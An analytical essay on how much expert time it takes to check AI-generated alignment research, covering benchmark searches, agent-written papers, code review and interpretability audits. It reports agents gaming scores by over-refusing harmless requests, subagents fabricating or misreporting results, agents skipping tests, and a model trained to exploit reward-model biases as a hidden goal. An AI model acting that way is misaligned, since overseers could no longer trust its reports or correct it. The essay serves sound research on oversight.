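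The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed the check on ability. The highest-scoring method, which targets reward hacking, also lost 10 points on school maths. Any one of these drops could be noise. But if scores were equally likely to rise or fall and the results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Several of the problems share a target model, so the results aren't fully independent, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

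Chen and colleagues appear to have changed their wording to match the data. They describe the methods as "preserving general capability" in a PDF that seems to be the earlier text. The abstract of the version on Anthropic's blog has the more accurate "largely preserving".

A stronger check would mostly take machine time. A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 takes about 16 times as many questions, or 3,200 instead of 200. Running that many may be too slow for 1,601 methods but would be manageable for ten winners. It would take expert time only if somebody had to write the extra questions.

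### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. On all seven problems, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%. However, the 85% is the average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The best agent method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

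A second expert reviewed every human proposal for technical soundness before it could enter the study. The test saved expert time on the agents' methods, which had only automatic checks until the end.

### Where the expert time goes

Before using a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the answers were right, that the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour and that it wasn't a near-copy of another. Each of the ten problems had three to five benchmarks plus a held-out one, which comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items in total. At two minutes an item, which is a guess, the reading would take 67 to 100 hours, or about three minutes per method when averaged over the 1,601 methods.

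This estimate leaves out the time spent designing the study and reading benchmarks that were rejected. It also leaves out the largest item, the time spent building the benchmarks, because other researchers had already built most of them.

The arithmetic from the first section can be extended to show when a test is worth building. Let F be the expert hours that go into building and validating it, and suppose that it leads to m good results. If an expert still spends v hours confirming each one, a good result takes F/m + v hours. Without the test it takes v/p, where p is the yield. The test therefore saves time if

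F/m < v(1 − p)/p.

With the earlier illustrative values of v = 20 and p = 0.25, the limit is 60 hours of test-building per good result. If the yield p is 5% instead, the limit is 380 hours, so a test saves the most time when good candidates are rare. If half of the methods that do well on the test fail when an expert examines them, the limit at a yield of 25% falls to 40 hours. A test that takes 500 hours to build would then have to lead to at least 13 good results to save time.

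How many winning methods hold up on further testing depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem it closed 2% and −12%, so the model got worse on one of them.

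They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved on its own benchmark. On average, a team's winning method made almost no difference on the tests the team hadn't been scored on. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict how well results from a given benchmark would carry over, so designing a good test may take several experiments.

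The designers also have to think of ways a model could score well without becoming safer. The easiest is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 but was disqualified for refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored 22. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and added a check for it beforehand, but designers can only do that for shortcuts they think of, and in April none of the shortcuts had been predicted.

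### Confirming the winners

The rest of the expert time goes into the few methods at the top of the ranking. For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different points in the ranking. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
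| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from good ones, but above the middle of the ranking, a higher score brought little or no extra safety in the audit. With only four methods for each of two problems, this is weak evidence. The agents' methods grew more complex over each run, so if the pattern holds, a simpler method from the upper half of the ranking might be nearly as safe as the winner and quicker for an expert to understand.

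Confirmation is harder for a model that a company intends to release. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But this time the agent was tuning its solutions to the Petri audit, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Before relying on the result, the company would need a new audit and probably another round of training.

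### Does designing evaluations become the bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues conclude that the key bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. In its shorter account, Anthropic says only that the bottleneck "could become evaluation".

There is good evidence that a shortage of ideas no longer limits progress on tasks like these. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents still need someone to choose the problem, but then they seem to find workable methods without an expert's suggestions.

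If agents could also design the tests, the bottleneck would move again. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried having an agent design tests at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The agent, running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had ten rounds to build a benchmark of ten research tasks. After each round, it saw how well AI models had solved the tasks and how an AI reviewer had assessed the tasks' quality.

When the agent worked without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the agent's benchmark, so the benchmark could barely distinguish a good model from a better one. When the team gave the agent a one-sentence topic, Opus 5 scored 83 on a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections and 91 on one about avoiding research ideas that have already failed. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, the scores fell to 66 and 84.

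These results suggest that detailed human direction still helps, though the evidence is thin. Only one run had no direction, and the agent chose its own topic in that run, so part of the difference may come from the topic. A low score can also mean that a task is broken, and the AI reviewers meant to rule this out ran on the same model that had built the benchmark. The tasks measure research skill, not alignment failures. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve. They don't report how long the human direction took.

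Wen and colleagues' conclusion fits the August study less well than it first appears. Most of that study's benchmarks already existed, so the experts had to choose and validate them, which is much quicker than inventing them. In the April study, the method that failed in production had already done well on the test. A better test might have predicted the failure, but the team found it by running the method on the real system, which they would have had to do anyway.

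Sometimes the limit is machine time. The August agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many such runs. If one method needed three days of testing, an agent with a 48-hour budget couldn't finish testing even one, however well designed the test was.

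No benchmark exists for new or rare failures, so the agents have nothing to improve against until somebody builds one. It may not be possible to build one for fuzzy tasks, where competent experts disagree about what counts as success.

Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new curation for each model, because the tasks become easier as models grow more capable. Developers therefore have to spend part of F again with each new generation of models, and the shorter the time between generations, the fewer good results each version of the test can produce.

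## How long does it take to check an experiment that has no fixed test?

Many alignment experiments have no fixed test for scoring the result. If an AI agent reports that a training method makes a model more deceptive, an expert has to decide whether the agent measured deception at all, whether the comparison was fair and whether the conclusion follows. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closest to testing this kind of checking. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, and researchers who wrote those papers reviewed what the agents produced.

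### Two papers written by agents

One question, directly relevant to alignment, is whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, can be split into separate traits that researchers control by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the data change, and the agent had to design an alarm that detects the fall from the model's inner workings, without seeing the right answers.

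The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for GPUs. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results as conference papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

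They rejected both papers anyway. The persona paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had dropped their better ideas after small, weak experiments and then stuck with the remaining ones. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw many of the same failures.

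Two rejections are very weak evidence about the yield, p. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors gave a median forecast of 30% that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. If p were 30%, both papers would have been rejected 49% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models.

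### What the reviewers objected to

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the persona paper, objected to how the agent had measured traits. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and counted how many of the model's words came from a list of words typical of that trait. A model could score well by learning the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way. Africa also wanted a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions, to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of training in general.

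The problems were in the choice of experiments and in what the agents concluded from them. Rerunning the code would not have exposed either problem, because it would have produced the same numbers. The agents had made rerunning easy, with a single script that reproduces every result. Kirgis and colleagues also went through the code and found no significant reward hacking.

Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper and couldn't tell which alarm had produced one of the main tables, because the text described one method and the appendix another. The agent had also written its own version of a competing method, although the original code was public. Somebody would have to run the original code to learn whether the agent had beaten the competing method or only a poor copy of it.

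The agent's main conclusion, inferred from a handful of failed attempts, was that no signal from inside the model could make a better alarm. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, but he also wrote that, in his experience, the particular signals it tried don't work. He could confirm that part of the result from memory, whereas most other reviewers would have had to run experiments. Like the experts who set the First Proof problems, he had a head start, and on a new question there may be no reviewer who has one.

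Both reviewers found the papers hard to read, even after the team had asked the agents for a clearer version. Africa described the persona paper as "dense and heavily hedged". Some of the hedging arose because the agents often responded to criticism from AI reviewers by adding another caveat instead of running a better experiment. Each caveat may be honest, and Nguyen praised the candour, but a person still has to read them all and work out which matter.

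A sound paper might take longer to check than these two did, because a reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw but has to check every part the conclusion depends on before accepting it. Times from rejected papers may therefore underestimate how long it takes to approve a good one.

### How many hours?

Kirgis and colleagues say only that in-depth grading takes "days", which is one reason they studied just two papers. They don't give hours for the reviews. The only figure in hours is in the team's blog post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and it covers the agents' logs, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did.

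| Task | Time | Who did the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the question in the original paper | Months | Humans | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Attempting the same question | Six days at most | AI | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Reviewing an agent's paper in depth | Days | Humans who had worked on the question | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Reviewing a conference paper without knowing who wrote it | "A few hours" (a remark, not a measurement) | Humans | Kirgis and colleagues |
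| Reading the code that the agents wrote | Not given | Humans | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Analysing the agents' logs | Over 100 hours for the whole study | Humans, with some help from AI | *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* |

The team analysed the logs to learn why the agents had failed, which takes longer than deciding whether to trust a result. But that decision may require the logs too, because a finished paper doesn't show how many analyses the agent tried before one worked. In this study, subagents made up or misreported results five times. The main agent caught all five, so the papers contained no trace of them.

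To estimate roughly how much the choice matters, suppose that an expert working alone would need three months, or 480 hours, to answer a question like these, and that a review takes two working days, or 16 hours. If the expert also spends 50 hours on the logs, about half of the study's hundred hours, the check takes 66 hours. The figures are guesses, except for the study's total. Because both questions are specific, the expected time is v + (1 − p)T, as for the monitor in the first section.

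At a yield of 25%, the expert needs 376 hours with the short check and 426 with the long one, compared with 480 without AI. Even if checking took no time, the total would be 360 hours, because the expert still has to do the work by hand three times out of four. Raising the yield to 50% would cut the total to 306 hours with the long check. For questions like these, better agents would save more time than faster checking. But at a yield of 10%, the total with the long check is 498 hours, so the expert would save time by not using the agent.

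Reviewers could spend less time, as conference reviewers do. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference for which both original papers were written, tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested its own process by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Some of this disagreement comes from haste or from reviewers working outside their specialty, but some comes from differing views of what makes a paper good enough, which longer reviews would not resolve.

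### What the checker has to work with

A checker can save time if the agent leaves a good record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at what 24 automated research systems make available to outsiders. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run. (A seed fixes the random choices in an experiment, so that a second run repeats them.) Only 38% report any method for checking that an idea is new.

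Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between what these systems claim and what a reviewer can verify. They list several ways a finished manuscript can mislead, such as a weak comparison method, an invented citation, or a result picked afterwards from many attempts. The code alone does little to help a reviewer detect the last of these, because it produces the chosen result and may contain no record of the other attempts.

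The survey describes some of its rates as only directional, because two people coding the same paper agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. The sample is small, and five of the 24 systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry. The survey also covers only public material. A laboratory that runs its own agents can keep every log, so it can get the evidence more easily but has more trouble finding time to read it.

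### A journal with 42% more submissions

Academic journals already have to judge large numbers of manuscripts that AI helped to write. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, using a program called Pangram to estimate how much of each text AI had written. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

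Of the submissions since then, 11.9% of those with little or no AI writing received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with 3.2% of those with an AI score of 70% or more. If an invitation counts as a sign of quality, the journal has to consider about 8 manuscripts with little or no AI writing to find a promising one, compared with about 31 heavily AI-written manuscripts. An invitation reflects the judgment of people who had read the manuscript, though it doesn't prove that the paper is sound.

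The manuscripts also became harder to read. By January 2026, writing quality was 1.28 standard deviations below its level five years earlier, and texts with higher AI scores tended to be less readable. So p fell while v probably rose, though the journal has not published how many hours editors spent. Editors can reject some weak papers without sending them to reviewers, and they did this more often with heavily AI-written papers, which limits the extra time spent checking.

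The journal responded by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Since submissions rose by only 42%, each senior editor should have had about 29% fewer to handle, yet the journal still describes a heavy strain. Each manuscript may now take more work, or the editors may have had too many to begin with. Reviewers also seem to be giving editors less help, since AI-heavy reviews had no detectable link with editors' final decisions.

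Management research is very different from alignment research, and authors under pressure to publish, like bug-bounty hunters, have a reason to submit weak work. Older models also wrote much of the text. Pangram misjudges some individual manuscripts, so the figures are more reliable for trends than for any one paper.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software has better measurements, because companies keep a record of every change and review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version.

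The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. In He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI, so this estimate is less firm than one from a randomised trial.

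Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left at least one written review comment on 21%, down from 39%. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Careful checking per reviewer hardly increased, even though there was far more to check. Reviews with comments made up 21% of 3.1 times the earlier volume, so there were about 1.7 times as many as before, which is only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

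In the simple model from the first section, results that experts have no time to check wait in a queue. This company instead merged many pull requests that no human had reviewed. Their share rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times as high, their number rose roughly ninefold.

Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge or a rejection, after allowing for their size. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision than other pull requests. This is calendar time, and He and colleagues have no record of how many minutes reviewers spent reading, so the extra 20% may include hours in which nobody was looking at the code.

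Pull requests that got a commented review had not returned to their earlier speed by 2026. Before the rise, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merge. That threshold reached 114 hours at the peak and was about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more pull requests skipped this kind of review.

### Did quality suffer?

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers weren't unusually likely to open a bug fix rather than a pull request for a new feature.

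These results offer only weak reassurance about the fall in reviewing. A high merge rate means little when the company has made merging easier. The rate was also not quite as flat as the main text implies; according to a footnote, it drifted from 91% to 85%. Reverts only catch mistakes that somebody has noticed, and He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

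Automated review also left work for people. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the surveyed developers said that when they review pull requests, they check whether the AI comments are valid. The survey found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a later stage of the work, the release of software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. But developers released only 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026)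 puts the increase in releases at 20%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard production function with that elasticity gives a sense of how strong the limit is:

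Y = (a·C^(−3) + (1 − a)·R^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here Y is the number of releases, C is coding activity, and R is all the other human work that a release needs. All three equal 1 before AI. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If C rises to 2.8, R stays at 1 and Y rises to 1.3, then a is about 0.57. With that value, unlimited coding would raise releases by 33%, barely more than the 30% already reached. If releases had risen by 20% instead of 30%, the limit would be 21%.

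This illustration uses one simple formula and assumes that the other human work never speeds up. Besides checking, that work includes deciding what to build, making the parts work together and judging whether users want the result. The study therefore supports the general point about human bottlenecks, but it does not show how much of the limit comes from review. It found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

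### What carries over to research

When reviewers at the software company had more work than they could handle, they kept writing comments at about the same rate and approved much of the rest without comment. An alignment team under pressure to use its agents' results could easily do the same, and its count of finished experiments would still look excellent.

Some of this already happens in AI research, since most experiments are also software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code, with less human review commentary per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He was describing a wider trend among his colleagues, though one researcher's account isn't a measurement.

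The reassuring figures on reverts apply much less well to experiments. Bad code often fails a test or breaks something a customer uses, and then somebody reverses the change. When a team accepts a wrong conclusion about a model, there may be no such failure to alert them. In Africa's complaint about the word lists, for example, the agent's code ran correctly and the error was in what the numbers meant. A team could build on such a result for months before another experiment contradicted it.

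Checking a paper can also be a bigger job than reviewing a code change. The median pull request at the company was 61 lines long in April 2026, and a reviewer usually knows what the change is for. An agent's paper may depend on hundreds of experiments, and the reviewer has to decide whether they were the right ones. So we can't estimate how much longer an AI-written experiment takes to check from a 20% longer review of AI-written code. Research teams can at least leave a doubtful result unused, while a company often needs the feature.

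### Checking a sample

If experts can't check everything, they can check a sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing it this way: independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. The researchers have to explain the design, the code and the results without help from AI. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes, but the auditors first have to study the code and the experiments, and the proposal includes no estimate of how long that would take.

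The chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the share of the work that would fail. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if f is 25% and 90 if f is 5%. At 20 expert hours per audit, an illustrative figure, that is 340 and 1,800 hours.

These audits test whether people understand the work, but a team can understand an experiment and still be wrong about what it shows. The same arithmetic applies if auditors check the results themselves. Sampling is most useful when nearly all the results are sound and the auditors want warning of a decline. With a yield of 25%, they would already expect most of the unchecked results to be bad, and finding a few bad ones wouldn't tell them which of the others to trust. If a decision about a model depends on one experiment, somebody still has to check that experiment.

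## How long does it take to check a claim about what happens inside a model?

Some alignment experiments study what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. They might claim that a direction in the activations (a particular weighted sum of the numbers) represents deception, or that a circuit (a small set of the model's components) carries out a certain computation.

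Both claims imply more than a correlation. If the weighted sum is high on a collection of deceptive texts, it could reflect crime, fiction or an unfriendly tone. If it represents deception, it should also be high when the model lies about a recipe, and changing the sum should change the model's behavior.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". They claim that it works out that the state is Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, without writing down either step.

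Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable model to imitate part of Claude so that they could find the steps behind an answer. The readable model's units, called features, often match a recognisable concept. A program then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features influenced one another and the answer. The researchers sorted related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Because the graph describes the imitation, they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model.

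### Testing the explanation

An explanation should predict cases beyond those used to find it. This matters a great deal for directions, which are weighted sums of activations, because a model may have thousands of activations at each point in a text. With 4,000 activations and only 200 texts sorted into two groups, some weighted sum will almost always separate the groups perfectly, even if the researcher sorted the texts by tossing a coin.

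*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for circuits. One language model writes a label for a group of components, and another uses the label to predict how much each word of a prompt contributes to the group's activity. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true contributions. For eight groups involved in the capitals question, labels written by people averaged 0.78 and those written by AI 0.77. The AI labels had an advantage because the program makes several attempts at each label, scores them on the same prompts it used to write them, and keeps the best.

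Published explanations can fail on new cases too. Earlier researchers had described one component of a small model as a "previous-token head", which attends to the word just before. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it paid most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A correct explanation should also predict what happens when researchers change the component. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, as the graph had predicted. They then suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had finalized their labels before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the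 results.

A language model can write a plausible description of even a random group of features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model describe groups of features. They then gave a model each description and ten features, and asked which feature belonged to the group, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model was right 67% of the time for groups that people had assembled and 22% of the time for random groups. A description therefore has to beat the score for random groups, not just the score for guessing.

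Interventions also need to be compared with a random baseline, since damaging any part of a model may hurt its performance. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group of features with an equal number of random features from the same layers. In one project that Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Story is Not the Science*, an AI agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions. Removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

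An explanation can pass all these tests and still be only part of how the model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, as if the model had partly memorised the answer. The model therefore uses Texas but doesn't rely on it alone. Looking for other explanations is probably the hardest part of the check to schedule, because nobody can list them all in advance.

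### A few hours per prompt

In March 2025, Anthropic said that understanding the circuits its method found took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel and colleagues estimated that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, cites an estimate from a podcast that an experienced person needs about two hours. All of these figures are researchers' estimates rather than measured times.

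Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At two hours a prompt, that comes to about eight hours per useful explanation, not counting the time spent testing it.

Later tools have made the early steps much faster. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, can generate a graph in seconds, and it reported that its users had made almost 5,000. At two hours each, reading them all would take about 10,000 hours, or five and a half working years. Patel and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to automate the grouping and labelling, which cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one.

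Their program found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture how the model adds. They also ran it on 1,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, a job that would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand. Another model picked out ten graphs for people to read, and two were interesting. The team didn't read the other 990, so the filter may have missed some interesting graphs.

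These tools mostly reduce the time it takes to produce an explanation. An expert who wants to rely on an explanation still has to test it, and now has far more explanations to choose from.

### Timing the checkers

Bai and colleagues measured how long people take to check interpretability research. They collected 30 projects, of which an AI agent carried out 20 and people wrote ten. Half of the agent's projects replicated published work, and the other half addressed open questions. Three of the authors acted as experts. For each project, one expert read the report, ran the code and tested whether the findings held on a new model or new data.

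| Type of project | Average time for one expert |
|---|---|
| AI replication of published work | 1.0 hours |
| AI work on an open question | 2.3 hours |
| Project written by people | 3.35 hours |

These times are much shorter than the days that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers needed for the two AI-written papers in the previous section. This is partly because Bai and colleagues gave their experts a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It covers points such as whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code runs, but not rival explanations. One example was enough for a finding to count as holding on a new model. The replications were also of circuits with published descriptions, which probably made them quicker to judge.

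The experts recorded 87 failures in that time. An AI checker with the same checklist found 67 of these and 51 others, so the experts had caught 63% of the 138 known failures. Some of the 51 are matters of interpretation, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant, but others affect the conclusion. In the project on unanswerable questions, the expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient, while the AI checker pointed out that random components had a larger effect than the claimed circuit.

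A method that ecologists use to count animals can roughly estimate how many failures both checkers missed. If the two worked independently, the estimated total is 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153, which leaves 15 that neither found. The true number missed could well be higher, because failures that are hard for one checker to see are often hard for the other.

No one seems to have directly measured how long a person takes to spot a plausible but wrong explanation. Researchers could do this by mixing known errors into a set of sound explanations and timing experts as they look for the errors. Bai and colleagues timed whole projects and had no complete list of the errors to compare with what the experts found.

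### Explanations written by AI

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided this problem by using 84 small models built from known programs, so they knew what each component did. They gave AI agents the circuit and asked them to explain it. Each agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, tested the idea with an experiment and tried again if the test failed.

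With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent described the overall task correctly 83% of the time. Its descriptions of single components were the best of the four models tested, but they averaged only 0.59 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). The team then studied a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Three people rated the descriptions of the circuit's ten components. Gemini got seven wrong, GPT-5.4 got one wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got none wrong but two only partly right.

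Gemini's errors could easily convince a hurried reader. It often found that a component's signal matched the answer and concluded that the component helped produce that answer, when changing the component made little difference. Results from one circuit can't establish which of the three models is best at this, and all three now have successors. But they do show that a good score on small, purpose-built models may not carry over to a real one.

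Agents also skip the tests. When Khan and colleagues let Claude Code work on 31 of the tasks without a set procedure, it changed a component to test its explanation in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it guessed from examples of the model's answers without loading the model. It still identified the overall task in 77% of cases, as often as the agent with the set procedure. A checker who looked only at the final answers wouldn't know which ones the agent had evidence for.

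A claim about what happens inside a model is much easier to check when there is a log of how it was tested. InterpAgent, a system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), links each explanation to its tests and results. An expert can then start by checking whether a test could have proved the explanation wrong, which should take less time than designing a new test.

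Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one is quick, but it can mislead. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the components of a famous circuit from memory. They then mixed scrambled data into its experimental results, and its accuracy on that circuit hardly fell until the scrambled share passed 70%. The model may have relied on memory or recovered the pattern despite the noise. Either way, a match with the published answer is weak evidence that the agent would succeed on a circuit nobody has explained.

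### A time for the Dallas claim

Suppose an AI system reports that an open model such as Gemma-2-2B answers the Dallas question using Texas as an intermediate step, and an expert wants to check this from scratch. The table lists the steps. None of the human times were measured.

| Step | Expert hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what the claim predicts | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Generate the graph | Almost none | Neuronpedia reports a few seconds |
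| Group and label the features by hand | 1–2 | Estimate given by Patel and colleagues |
| Try the explanation on other cities | 1 | Assumed |
| Suppress "Texas" and swap in "California" | 1 | Assumed |
| Repeat with matched random features | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Look for rival explanations | 2 | Assumed |
| Reach a verdict and write it down | 0.5 | Assumed |

The total is 6.5 to 7.5 hours. It falls to 5.75 hours if a language model does the labelling and the expert spends 15 minutes reviewing the labels. Automating labelling, which used to be the slow step in understanding a graph, would save less than a quarter of the time needed to check this claim. A laboratory that makes many similar claims would probably save more by writing the intervention code once and reusing it.

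If Gemma behaved as Claude did, the expert would accept that the model uses Texas but reject any claim that it uses only Texas. The swap would be the most persuasive evidence, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to make a model name the capital of California.

A claim about deception would take longer to check. Anyone can look up the capital of California, but for each new test of a "deception" direction, somebody has to decide whether the model was deceiving, mistaken or playing a role. The relevant text may also run to thousands of words instead of ten. The Dallas example can't show how much longer the check would take, because most of the extra time would go into judgements that the example doesn't need.

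### Models with a planted goal

The claim that a model has no hidden goal is even harder to check, because the expert doesn't know what to look for. In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal and see whether investigators can find it. Because the researchers know what the goal is, they can count how often a search fails.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with such a goal. It had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for answers that urge people to vote. Of 50 continuations of a conversation about law schools, 56% encouraged the user to vote and 42% reminded the user to call 911. When the researchers suppressed the features linked to the biases, these shares fell to 0% and 6%.

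The same model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph showed that stronger influences towards chocolate didn't pass through those features. A checker who took the changed answer as proof that the bias features were responsible would have missed most of the explanation.

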